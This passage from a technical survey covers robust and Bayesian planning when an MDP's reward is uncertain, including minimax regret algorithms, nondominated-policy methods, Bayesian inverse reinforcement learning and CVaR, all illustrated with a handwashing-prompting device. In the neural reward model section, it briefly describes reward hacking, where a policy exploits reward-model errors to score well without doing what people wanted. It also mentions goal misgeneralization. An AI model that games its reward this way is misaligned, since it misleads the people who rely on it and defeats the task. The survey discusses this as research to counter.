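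The percentile criterion places no limit on how badly a policy does in the excluded cases. Regan and Boutilier object that it is not fully Bayesian and gives no performance bounds. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) is more favourable, because a guarantee that holds with high confidence makes a policy less likely to disappoint people after deployment. If the guaranteed value is too low, they can collect more data or use a different strategy. Optimising the criterion is NP-hard in general. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) finds that the problem can be solved efficiently for some forms of uncertainty but is highly intractable for others.

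Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, leave the choice to the user. Their method computes every policy whose performance under a best-guess model cannot be improved without lowering worst-case performance. If the best guess in the handwashing example is the centre of the rectangle, A is worth 5.5 both there and at worst, while B is worth 6.5 at the centre and 5 at worst. C is worse than both by either measure. A caregiver could then choose between A and B by deciding whether gaining 1 under the best guess justifies a possible loss of 0.5.

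These objections are most serious when the feasible set is wide and its bounds are guesses. They matter less as answers shrink the set, because a policy's max regret cannot increase when rewards are ruled out. There is also some evidence that minimax regret does well when the true reward is not a worst case. In the 2009 experiments, the hidden rewards were drawn at random, and policies chosen by minimax regret had much lower true regret than policies chosen by maximin. This shows that protecting against the worst regret need not reduce performance much in ordinary cases, whereas protecting against the worst value often does. It doesn't show that minimax regret would beat a planner with a good probability distribution over rewards.

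The guarantee fails if the true reward is outside the set. One wrong answer can exclude it, and the device would then keep reporting a low max regret that no longer applies.

### Computing the policy

With three policies and two unknown costs, a table is enough. A realistic MDP has far too many policies to list, so the planner treats the occupancy frequencies f as unknowns and solves a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints:

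minimise δ subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every feasible reward r and every policy g,

where f must also satisfy the bookkeeping condition for a real policy. Each constraint is linear in f and δ because r and g are fixed within it. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many constraints.

Most of these constraints are redundant. For a given reward, the planner needs only the constraint for the best policy under that reward, since every other rival gives a smaller regret. It also needs to consider only the rewards at the corners of the feasible set. The value of the best policy is convex in r and the value of f is linear in r, so the regret, which is their difference, is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner. There can still be many corners. A random MDP with ten states, five actions and an independent interval for each reward has 50 unknown rewards and therefore 2⁵⁰ corners, more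 than a quadrillion.

Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method uses Benders' decomposition to generate constraints only as needed. It alternates between a master problem and a subproblem. The master problem finds the policy with the smallest max regret under the constraints collected so far. The subproblem finds the feasible reward and rival policy that make that policy's regret as large as possible. If this regret is larger than the master problem's value, the method adds a constraint for that reward and rival policy and repeats. If the two values are equal, all remaining constraints are already satisfied, so the policy is optimal.

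Suppose the handwashing device starts with A. The adversary picks p = 0 and B as the rival, for a regret of 2.5. This regret doesn't depend on c, which we set to 9. The master problem then minimises regret at that corner alone, which gives B with zero regret. The adversary responds with p = 1.5, c = 3 and C as the rival, for a regret of 2. With both constraints in place, the master problem returns the mixture of B and C, with a max regret of 14/9. The adversary cannot raise the regret of this mixture above 14/9, so the method stops after using two of the four corners. If only unrandomised policies are allowed, the same two constraints lead to B, with a max regret of 2.

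The master problem is almost the same as the standard linear program for an MDP and is quick to solve. The subproblem is much harder, because the adversary chooses both r and g, and their product r·g is not linear. Regan and Boutilier avoid the product by working with values. Let V(s) be the value of the adversary's policy from state s, and let Qₐ(s) be the value of taking action a in s and then following that policy. For each state and action they introduce a variable Iₐ(s) that is 1 if the adversary takes a in s and 0 otherwise, with exactly one 1 per state. The constraints are

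V(s) ≥ Qₐ(s) and V(s) ≤ Qₐ(s) + M(1 − Iₐ(s)) for every action a,

where M is a large constant. For the chosen action, the M term vanishes and the two constraints force V(s) to equal Qₐ(s). For the other actions, M is large enough to make the second constraint harmless. The adversary's total value is then the average of V over starting states, which is linear. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has one such variable for every state-action pair, and the exact method is practical only for small MDPs.

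A version that needs less computation lets Iₐ(s) take fractional values. Its V is unreliable because it can include a fraction of M, but the reward it returns still lies in the feasible set. The planner solves an ordinary MDP for that reward and obtains a regret that the policy could have. Over 100 runs on random MDPs, this linear relaxation gave an average error in minimax regret well under 10 per cent, and the error did not grow with the number of states.

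The relaxed adversary may miss the most damaging reward, so it can only underestimate regret. The planner therefore gets a lower bound on minimax regret, and the procedure may no longer converge to the exact answer. This is acceptable when the planner only needs a good policy for choosing its next question. Before reporting a guarantee to the caregiver, it would have to solve the exact subproblem at least once, for the policy it will use.

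Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP, would avoid the large program by working backwards one step at a time. But it can overstate regret, because it lets the adversary choose a different reward at each step. Suppose the device prompts at the morning wash and calls the caregiver at the evening wash. The adversary could set p = 1.5 and c = 3 in the morning, for a regret of 2, then p = 0 and c = 9 in the evening, for a regret of 7. The total, ignoring discounting, is 9. But the caregiver has the same costs all day, and no single pair gives a regret above 7. Constraint generation makes the adversary use one reward function throughout.

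The subproblem can also include advice about behaviour. In *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Benavent and Zanuttini (2018) consider a user who watches the policy and says which action would be best in a particular state. They set Iₐ(s) to 1 for that action, so the adversary can use only rewards under which the advice is correct. If the user says only that the action would be better than the agent's, its Q-value must be at least as high as that of the agent's action. The rewards that fit such advice need not form a convex set, but the mixed-integer program can still handle them because it already contains the adversary's choice of action.

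Benavent and Zanuttini also let the user name the outcome that motivates an action. In their example, a driver tells a satellite navigation device to take the slower of two roads because that road has a view of a canyon. If the driver gives only the action, the device may follow the slower road briefly and then switch to the faster one. If the driver also gives the reason, the device stays on the slower road as far as the canyon.

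### Policies that could be optimal

The adversary's rival policy is always the best policy for some feasible reward. Such policies are called nondominated, and a planner that has a list of them needs to search only that list for rivals. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) replaces the mixed-integer subproblem with one small linear program per policy on the list. Each program finds the reward that gives its policy the greatest advantage over the current policy. On random MDPs with three to seven states and five actions, this took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version.

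A, B and C are all nondominated. Suppose there were also a policy D that prompted once and led to a finished wash 66 per cent of the time, for a value of 6.6 − p. D is better than A when p is below 1.1 and better than B when p is above 1.4, but it is never better than both, so it is dominated. The adversary therefore never needs to choose D. The planner might still choose it if it cannot randomise, because D's max regret is 1.9, slightly less than B's. With randomisation, the planner does not need D either. Tossing a fair coin between A and B also gives one prompt on average and leads to a finished wash 67.5 per cent of the time, which is better than D for every reward.

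The best achievable value as a function of the reward is

V(r) = max over policies f of f·r.

Each policy's value forms a plane over the rectangle of possible costs. V is the height of the highest plane at each point, so it is piecewise linear and convex. The planes of dominated policies lie below V everywhere. The same shape occurs in partially observable MDPs, where the planner cannot see the state and a plan's value is linear in the probabilities the planner assigns to the states. Researchers had already developed algorithms for finding the planes that form such a surface, and Regan and Boutilier adapted one called Witness.

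Their version, πWitness, starts its list with a policy that is optimal for an arbitrary reward. It then considers small changes to each policy on the list. One such change is to take a different action in the starting state and follow the old policy afterwards. For each change, a linear program looks for a feasible reward under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If one exists, the algorithm solves the MDP for that reward and adds the optimal policy to the list. Regan and Boutilier prove that, as long as the list is incomplete, at least one such change to a listed policy will reveal a missing one, so the search ends only when the list is complete.

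The number of nondominated policies depends far more on the number of unknown reward values than on the number of states. With a reward that depended on two features, increasing the number of states from four to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from 3.5 to 11.3. When the number of states was fixed at 64, increasing the number of unknown reward values had a much greater effect.

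| Reward dimension | Nondominated policies (average) | Running time of πWitness (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

This is another reason to prefer additive rewards, which limit the number of values that can vary. The running times are less of a problem than they look, because a planner can build the list before anyone starts answering questions. The list depends on the transition model and the initial bounds, so several users can share it. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy build their method around this reuse in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*. They approximate the nondominated set once, without user input, and then search it separately for each user. To keep the set small, they group changes that affect the reward counts in similar ways and discard policies that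 would add little.

### Shorter lists and their errors

Regan and Boutilier also bound the error from planning with an incomplete list of policies. If the best listed policy falls short of the true optimum by at most ε for every feasible reward, the planner understates minimax regret by at most ε, and the max regret of the policy it chooses exceeds the true minimum by at most 2ε.

If the device left C off its list of rivals, the best remaining policy would fall short of C by at most 1.5. This happens when p = 1.5 and c = 3, where C is worth 7 and the best remaining policy is worth 5.5. Without C as a rival, B's max regret would appear to be 0.5 instead of 2. The planner would still choose B among the unrandomised policies, but it would understate the possible loss by the full 1.5.

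A short list of policies often approximates minimax regret well. On random MDPs with 256 states and a six-dimensional reward, 500 policies kept the average error below 2 per cent. πWitness built the list in less than two hours, and solving for minimax regret with it took under 0.4 seconds, fast enough to do between questions. πWitness reached this accuracy by giving priority to policies that had raised the surface most when it added them. But it does not bound ε as it runs. The error was measured against the exact answer, and computing that in practice would make the approximation pointless.

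The nondominated region vertex algorithm, which Regan and Boutilier published in 2011, provides the missing bound on ε. It divides the set of feasible rewards into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within each region, the value of the best listed policy is linear in the reward and the optimal value is convex, so the shortfall between them is greatest at a corner. The algorithm therefore checks only the corners. It adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest shortfall to the list, redraws the regions and repeats until every shortfall is below a chosen threshold, which is then a proven upper bound on ε.

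With only A and B listed, the line p = 1.25 separates their regions. The shortfall is 1.5 at the two corners where c = 3 and p is 1.25 or 1.5, and zero at the other four corners. C is optimal at both corners with a shortfall, so the algorithm adds C and the list is complete.

In tests with 128 states, the error bound fell to well under 1 per cent of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1 per cent after 2,000. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its advantage shrank as the number of reward dimensions grew.

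The user's answers can rule out policies on the list. For example, if the caregiver says that the penalty for a prompt is at most 1, policy A can no longer be optimal, and the device can delete it. Regan and Boutilier delete policies in this way during elicitation and use the freed space to add others that reduce the error over the rewards that remain feasible. The planner can stop asking when its computed minimax regret plus the error bound is below the tolerance. They tested this method on a model of a prompting device.

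*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) presents a faster way to build a complete list of the policies that are optimal for some possible reward. A policy is optimal if no single change of action improves its value in any state. For a fixed policy, this condition is a set of linear inequalities in the reward, which define the region of rewards where the policy is optimal. The algorithm steps just across each border of the region, solves the MDP there to find the neighbouring policy, and continues until it has visited every region. In the handwashing example, it could start from B and find A across the line p = 1.25, then C across the line c = 2 + 2p.

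The work at each step doesn't depend on how many policies the algorithm has already found, so its running time grows linearly with the length of the list. In πWitness, each linear program has a constraint for every listed policy, so the programs take longer to solve as the list grows. Oh and Kim report improvements of several orders of magnitude on the larger problems.

They also tested an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the feasible set. On MDPs with 64 states and a four-dimensional reward, it brought the error in minimax regret below 5 per cent in 26 seconds on average, compared with 243 seconds for πWitness. However, it used about 730 policies, while πWitness used 72. The regret computation between questions solves a linear program for each policy on the list, so πWitness may make the user wait less between questions, even though it is the slower algorithm.

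### What the hardness result rules out

Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that computing the minimax regret strategy is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The difficulty comes from the adversary's problem of finding the worst reward, which means maximising a convex function. Such a function can have many separate peaks at different corners of the feasible set, so a search that improves the adversary's choice step by step can stop at a peak that is not the highest.

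The result concerns the hardest cases, and Xu and Mannor give efficient algorithms for favourable ones. Regan and Boutilier identify one such class, MDPs in which the number of nondominated policies grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP. Their πWitness algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of nondominated policies, so minimax regret can be computed in polynomial time for this class.

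Additive rewards can also leave the adversary few enough choices to check one by one. If each of the eight lines in Boger and colleagues' reward table had its own interval, the feasible set would have 256 corners. A planner could check them all, though each check would involve solving an MDP with 22 million states. The size of the state space, which makes even ordinary planning computationally demanding, would then be a greater obstacle than the NP-hardness of computing regret.

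Changing the criterion can also make the problem easier. Xu and Mannor efficiently compute policies that minimise a weighted sum of the mean and variance of regret. This criterion requires a probability distribution over the unknown parameters.

### When the dynamics are uncertain too

All the algorithms above assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities. If it doesn't, the same policy has different occupancy frequencies under each possible model, and its value is no longer a linear function of one vector f. Ahmed and colleagues deal with this by drawing samples that each specify all the rewards and transition probabilities for the task, so a sample can represent dependence between them. For example, if a person with severe dementia is both slower to respond and more upset by prompts, one sample can include both effects. The planner then looks for a single policy that minimises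 the largest regret over the samples.

This is still a hard optimisation problem. A mixed-integer program can represent it exactly for deterministic policies, but for randomised policies Ahmed and colleagues have to approximate products of unknowns with straight-line segments. They therefore also try two simpler measures in place of regret.

Cumulative expected myopic regret adds up, over time, the difference between each action's immediate reward and the best immediate reward available in the same state. Dynamic programming can minimise this regret when the uncertainties are independent, but the measure leaves out the later benefits of an action. At the sink, waiting always has a better immediate reward than prompting. If the reward for a finished wash depends only on reaching the finished state, policy A has a myopic regret of zero, although its max regret is 2.5. People find rewards hard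 to state because they confuse immediate reward with long-term value, and the measure has the same flaw. Ahmed and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between myopic and true regret, but the bound grows with the length of the task and the spread of the rewards.

One-step regret keeps the long-term values. It is the lowest regret that the planner could reach by changing its policy at no more than one time step. Every policy that minimises regret also minimises one-step regret, but the reverse isn't always true because an improvement might require changes at two steps together. In tests on inventory control and disaster rescue, optimising one-step regret consistently gave the lowest max regret, lower even than trying to minimise regret directly. Myopic regret came second in inventory control, where the researchers had a scalable method for it. Because the direct method was an approximation,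 these results favour optimising a substitute that can be solved over solving the original problem poorly, but they don't show that one-step regret is a better goal.

Sampling also limits the guarantee to the sampled cases. The largest regret over a set of samples is a lower bound on the largest regret over everything that could have been sampled, and Ahmed and colleagues use further statistical analysis to judge how robust their solutions are.

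*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) starts from a finite list of MDPs that share states, actions and a discount factor but may differ in their transitions, rewards and starting conditions. A policy's max regret is then easy to find, because the planner can evaluate the policy in each MDP and compare it with the best policy for that MDP. The approach suits a device with a few distinct kinds of user better than one with a continuous range of possible costs, which a short list can represent only roughly.

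Minimax regret is also used to train policies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies it to cases in which a trained policy remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. An adversary chooses a distribution over levels, which are particular configurations of the environment, and training looks for a policy whose expected regret is low even under the worst distribution. Exact solutions are not expected for either the policy or the adversary, so the paper defines approximate versions of the rule. One allows the policy's regret to be slightly above the minimum while the adversary still finds the true maximum. Others also allow the adversary to fall short of the maximum, which is closer to training, where the adversary has to search for levels. As with the linear relaxation, an adversary that misses the worst case makes the policy's regret look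 lower than it is.

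## Planning with a probability distribution over rewards

Minimax regret scores a policy by its worst case, even if hardly any caregiver has the costs that produce it. If some costs are known to be more likely than others, a planner can instead start from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and update it after each answer or observed action. The planner then uses the updated distribution, called the posterior, to choose its policy.

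### From evidence to probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(r | D) = P(D | r) · P(r) / P(D).

Here D is the evidence and P(r) is the prior. The response model gives the likelihood P(D | r), which is the probability of this evidence if r were the true reward. P(D) is the same for every reward and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Ramachandran and Amir applied this rule to behaviour in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). In their model, a person in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. The planner multiplies these probabilities across observations, which assumes that the person is trying to maximise their reward and not exploring. This assumption fails if, for example, a caregiver tries different prompts to find out what works. The planner also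 assumes that the person's policy stays the same over time, which fails if the caregiver loses patience as the day goes on.

With a probability distribution over rewards, the planner can learn from an expert who makes mistakes and doesn't provide a complete policy. Earlier methods looked for one reward that explained the expert's behaviour, although many rewards usually do. Ramachandran and Amir show that one of these methods, published by Ng and Russell in 2000, amounts to picking the most probable reward under a particular prior.

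The prior over rewards can reflect the type of task. A uniform prior makes all rewards between two limits equally likely. A Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero suits tasks in which most states have rewards near zero. For tasks with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a distribution with one peak at low rewards and another at high ones. For adventure games, they use the Ising model from physics, which lets similar states have related rewards.

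In the handwashing example, suppose p is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and the caregiver prefers policy B to policy A. B is worth 7 if p is 0.5 and 5 if p is 1.5, while A is worth 5.5 either way. With β = 1, the response model gives

P(prefers B | p = 0.5) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

P(prefers B | p = 1.5) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) ≈ 0.38.

The two values started out equally likely, so the probability of p = 0.5 rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.38), or about 0.68. If answers were assumed to be error-free, the same answer would have ruled out p = 1.5 permanently. Here p = 1.5 still has probability 0.32, and later answers can raise it again.

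### The best policy on average

Choosing the policy with the highest expected value turns out to be easy. The occupancy frequencies f don't depend on the reward, so

E[r·f] = E[r]·f.

The planner can replace the distribution with its mean and solve one ordinary MDP. If p and c are uniform over their ranges, their means are 0.75 and 6. A is then worth 5.5, B 6.5 and C 4, so the planner picks B.

The same policy also has the lowest expected regret, because regret is the best achievable value minus r·f, and the planner's choice of f affects only r·f. Ramachandran and Amir prove this result for a general class of losses. Maximising value and minimising regret can therefore lead to different policies only when the planner uses a criterion other than the average, such as the worst case in maximin and minimax regret. Averaging also removes the reason to randomise, because an ordinary MDP always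 has a deterministic optimal policy.

The mean reward may not be one that anyone could have. After the answer above, for example, the mean of p is 0.82, though p can only be 0.5 or 1.5. The mean is still the right value to use when choosing a policy, and it makes B worth 6.37. Using the most probable value, 0.5, would make B worth 7, which overstates its expected value.

This shortcut assumes that the posterior stays fixed. If the device will receive more answers and can change its policy afterwards, planning for the current mean reward does not account for the benefit of those answers.

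Averages also depend on the unit of reward, which made no difference when the planner compared policies under one reward at a time. If the caregiver had preferred A to B, the probability of p = 0.5 would fall to 0.23 and the mean of p would rise to 1.27, so A would beat B by 5.5 to 5.45. If the prompt is the unit instead, with a penalty of 1, and the probabilities stay the same, completion is worth 20 to a caregiver who had p = 0.5 and about 6.7 to one who had p = 1.5. The mean value of completion is then 9.7, and B beats A by 5.75 to 5.33. Every possible caregiver still ranks the policies as before, but the new unit gives more weight to the one who cares most about completion. Choosing a unit therefore means assuming how much a mistake matters to each possible caregiver.

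### Allowing for bad cases

The policy with the highest average value may do poorly for a caregiver whose reward function is unlikely. A common way to limit this risk is to maximize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level α is a policy's average value over the worst α share of the distribution. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst value, which maximin maximizes.

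With uniform costs, the worst tenth of cases for B has p between 1.35 and 1.5, so B's CVaR at 10 per cent is 5.15. The CVaR is 5.5 for A and 1.3 for C, so a planner using this measure picks A. At level α, B's CVaR is 5 + 1.5α, so B becomes the better choice once α exceeds one third. A planner using the percentile criterion already picks B at 20 per cent, because that criterion leaves out the bad cases that CVaR averages over.

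The risk here is that the planner has the wrong reward. The occupancy frequencies already average over the outcomes of individual washes, so a policy with a good CVaR can still produce some bad washes.

CVaR can also be written as an optimisation problem:

CVaR(f) = max over σ of { σ − (1/α) E[max(0, σ − r·f)] }.

When the planner represents the distribution by a finite list of sampled rewards, maximising this over σ and f is a linear program. The planner does not have to search for an adversary, which was the hard part of computing minimax regret.

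*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances expected return against CVaR, using weights the user chooses. In the handwashing example, a planner that uses CVaR at 10 per cent picks B once expected return has slightly more than a quarter of the weight. The paper reports better overall performance than both a worst-case method and one that ignores risk. However, the method takes the distribution over rewards as given, and the paper notes that obtaining one usually requires solving an MDP repeatedly.

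A planner with a demonstration can also measure each policy against the demonstrator, using r·f minus the demonstrator's r·g. Where the two have the same counts, the reward cancels out, so copying the demonstrator is a hedge against not knowing the reward. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that such a planner doesn't have to copy everything. It can depart from the demonstration where the posterior is confident that a state is good or bad, and so do better than the demonstrator. The paper also adapts the method to another measure, entropic risk,

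−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θ r·f)],

in which a larger θ means more caution. Unlike CVaR, it has a derivative everywhere, which helps methods that improve a policy in small steps. With θ = 1, B scores 6.15, between its average of 6.5 and its worst value of 5.

### Sampling the posterior

The update takes one line of arithmetic when p has two possible values, but when each of a thousand states has its own reward, the posterior is too complex to write down. The usual solution is to draw samples from it. Markov chain Monte Carlo does this by moving through the space of rewards so that the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's probability. The average of the samples then estimates the mean reward.

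Each step requires the likelihood at a new reward, which depends on Q*, and computing Q* requires solving the MDP. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by storing the current optimal policy. It proposes a move to a neighbouring point on a grid of rewards and checks whether changing the action in any single state would improve the policy under the new reward. If not, the policy is still optimal, and its Q-values are a linear function of the new reward. Otherwise, PolicyWalk updates the policy, which usually takes only a few steps. It then accepts or rejects the move according to how probable the new reward is relative to the current one.

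Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two deliberately imperfect simulated experts, one that had not finished learning the task and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method's reward estimates were substantially closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value.

They also prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states N. The proof requires all rewards to be at most of order 1/N. They regard this as harmless, because dividing every reward by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. But with β fixed, shrinking the rewards makes the expert's choices more random. The proof therefore covers cases in which each action is weak evidence, and has little bearing on an expert who rarely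 errs.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids most of the planning by sampling Q-values instead of rewards. Getting from rewards to Q-values means solving an MDP, but the reverse takes a single step:

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ].

The sampler, ValueWalk, can also use the gradient of the posterior, so it needs fewer random moves. It scales better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states, and the paper presents it as the first such sampler for problems with continuous states.

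### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The planner picks a family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. This is much faster than sampling, but the approximation can be no more accurate than the best match in that family.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with ValueWalk's switch to Q-values. Its method, QVIRL, trains a neural network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value of each state-action pair. The network also outputs a short vector for each pair, which QVIRL uses to compute how strongly the Q-values are correlated. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the predicted choices, so the values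 themselves may be very uncertain even when there is little uncertainty about the differences between them.

To recover rewards, QVIRL has to compute the maximum of several Gaussian quantities, which is not Gaussian. It approximates this maximum using a method from 1961 that takes the maximum of two quantities at a time and replaces the result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Training balances predicting the demonstrated actions against keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior.

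Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with ValueWalk and AVRIL, an earlier variational method, on 100 random grids of 64 states each. The learner saw five demonstrations of five steps each, so at least 39 states never appeared in them. The 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90.1 per cent of the time for QVIRL, 88.8 per cent for ValueWalk and 52.1 per cent for AVRIL. AVRIL keeps a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes its distribution over rewards far too narrow.

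They then derived two policies from each posterior, one with the best average and one with the best CVaR at 10 per cent. In the table, 0 is the return of random behaviour and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. The last two columns evaluate every policy under the ValueWalk posterior. Values there can exceed 100 because some sampled rewards allow higher returns than the true reward.

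| Policy | Return under true reward | Average return over posterior | Average over worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, best average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, best CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, best average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, best CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, best average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, best CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

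Risk-averse planning helped very little with QVIRL. It lowered the average return by about 17 points and raised the return in the worst tenth by 0.7 points, which is well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suspect that QVIRL captures the posterior's mean better than its tails, which a risk-averse planner depends on. Oddly, risk aversion helped most with AVRIL, the worst of the three posteriors.

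In the last row, the best policy for the true reward scores badly under the posterior because it passes through states that no demonstration covered. The evidence doesn't show that these states are safe, so it is reasonable for a planner using this posterior to avoid them, even though the result looks like a failure.

QVIRL also works on problems where sampling is impractical. Learning from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 on the Atari game Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior over rewards, scored 20.0 and 740. QVIRL therefore modelled the uncertainty with little loss of performance. It is still unknown whether its uncertainty estimates are accurate at this scale, because there was no sampled posterior to compare them with.

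### Neural reward models

A neural network can also learn rewards from comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) helped to establish this approach, using people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. The response model is the one for trajectories, with the network's output as the reward at each step. The paper estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of networks that differ in their starting weights and in the order in which they receive the data. The planner gains more information from asking about a comparison when the networks' predictions for it differ.

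An ensemble is simple, but it usually takes about five full training runs to produce only a handful of samples. Dropout trains one network and gets varied samples by switching off random parts of it, but several studies have found that this approximates the posterior poorly. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* instead uses the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the filter estimates the network's weights, using each answer to a preference query as a measurement.

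A Kalman filter stores the covariance between every pair of unknowns, which is too much for a whole network. The method therefore lets the weights θ vary in only 200 directions:

θ = Az + θ*.

Here θ* is a starting point from brief ordinary training, A holds the fixed directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers with a Gaussian distribution. After each answer, the filter moves the mean of z in proportion to the gap between the answer and the model's prediction, then shrinks the covariance. The filter uses each answer only once, whereas the other methods have to retrain on all previous answers.

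The filter has to approximate the curved response model with a straight line near the current estimate. This line is steepest when the model gives both options equal probability and almost flat when it gives one option a probability near 1. An answer that contradicts a near-certain prediction therefore changes the estimate very little, although under Bayes' rule it should change it a lot. This limits the effect of answers given by mistake, but it also makes the estimate hard to correct when a near-certain prediction is wrong.

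The main experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks, including running robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each method started with eight labelled comparisons and then requested 60 more from a simulated respondent, whose answers were wrong roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the time. Over the course of learning, the filter predicted held-out answers better than ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network. Its lead over Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) on the network's last layer was not statistically significant, but the filter took 12 minutes on average, compared with 780 for MCMC, and was about five times as fast as the ensemble.

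Better predictions did not lead to better policies. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all methods, close to or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. Training used the average reward across the sampled networks, as a planner that maximises expected value would, so the spread of the samples could help only by improving the choice of questions.

Much of the interest in this work comes from language models, whose developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback but have people compare two replies instead of two trajectories. A posterior over the reward could reduce the number of comparisons needed, and might also limit reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model to score well without doing what people wanted. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* cites earlier work that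 fitted Laplace approximations to reward models the size of language models, using techniques that train only a small number of added weights. The paper leaves reward hacking to future work and says it is unclear whether its method would work for models of that size.

### When the assumptions are wrong

The grid experiments tested QVIRL's approximation, and its intervals had good coverage. In those grids, the prior was the distribution that generated the rewards, the learner knew the correct β, and the demonstrators followed the response model exactly, none of which is guaranteed with a real caregiver.

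A planner that assumes the wrong β will be too sure or not sure enough. A caregiver with p = 0.5 and β = 1 will say they prefer A 18 per cent of the time. After that mistaken answer, a planner that knows β gives p = 0.5 a probability of 23 per cent, but one that assumes β = 3 gives it just over 1 per cent. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with every combination of four β values for the expert and the same four for the learner. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than they really were. With more demonstrations, assuming the correct value mattered more, and underestimating β still seemed safer than overestimating it.

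A missing feature is harder to notice. Suppose a caregiver's true p is 1.5, but they also value the company that a spoken prompt provides, which adds 1.5 to the value of policy B. B is worth 6.5 to them and A is worth 5.5, so with β = 1 they prefer B about 73 per cent of the time. The device still assigns probability only to p = 0.5 and p = 1.5. If the caregiver chooses B in 15 of 20 comparisons, the probability it assigns to p = 0.5 becomes 99.6 per cent.

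This does no harm as long as the choice is between A and B, because B is better. But if someone replaces the voice with a silent display that prompts as often and as effectively, the device will estimate the new policy's value at almost 7, when it is worth 5 to the caregiver, less than A. More comparisons of the spoken policy with A would only make the device more confident.

This problem can't be detected from the posterior alone. If answers are treated as error-free constraints, contradictions can leave no reward that satisfies them all, which shows that something is wrong. A posterior still adds up to one when answers contradict each other, so the planner's predictions have to be compared with new answers. In the example, the planner would predict that B wins 82 per cent of comparisons, while B would actually win 75 per cent, a gap too small to stand out in 20 answers.

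Such a check exposed a problem with the neural reward models. In the Kalman filter paper's experiment with comparisons from crowd workers, all five methods predicted the answers poorly. The paper suggests that the workers wanted different things. The response model assumes a single reward behind all the answers, and a Gaussian posterior has only one peak, so the filter can't represent two groups with opposite preferences.

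The prior matters most where there is little evidence. In states that no demonstration covered, the posterior relies on the prior and on what nearby behaviour implies. The device is less sensitive to the edges of the prior than minimax regret is to the edges of the feasible set. With an upper limit of 2 on p, minimax regret switches to A, but B is still worth 6 on average under a uniform prior. The shape of the prior matters more. If most caregivers had costs near the top of the original range, the mean of p could exceed 1.25 and A would be the better choice. If the prior gives the true reward zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise that probability.

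### Two kinds of guarantee

A Bayesian planner can promise low regret too, but the promise has a different form. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a policy that is "probably approximately correct":

Pr(regret ≤ ε | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over rewards drawn from the posterior. For policy B, minimax regret guarantees a loss of at most 2 for every caregiver in the rectangle. If all points in the rectangle are equally likely, the Bayesian guarantee is a loss of at most 1 with 97 per cent probability. When δ is zero, the Bayesian guarantee becomes a bound on max regret, except on a set of rewards with total probability zero.

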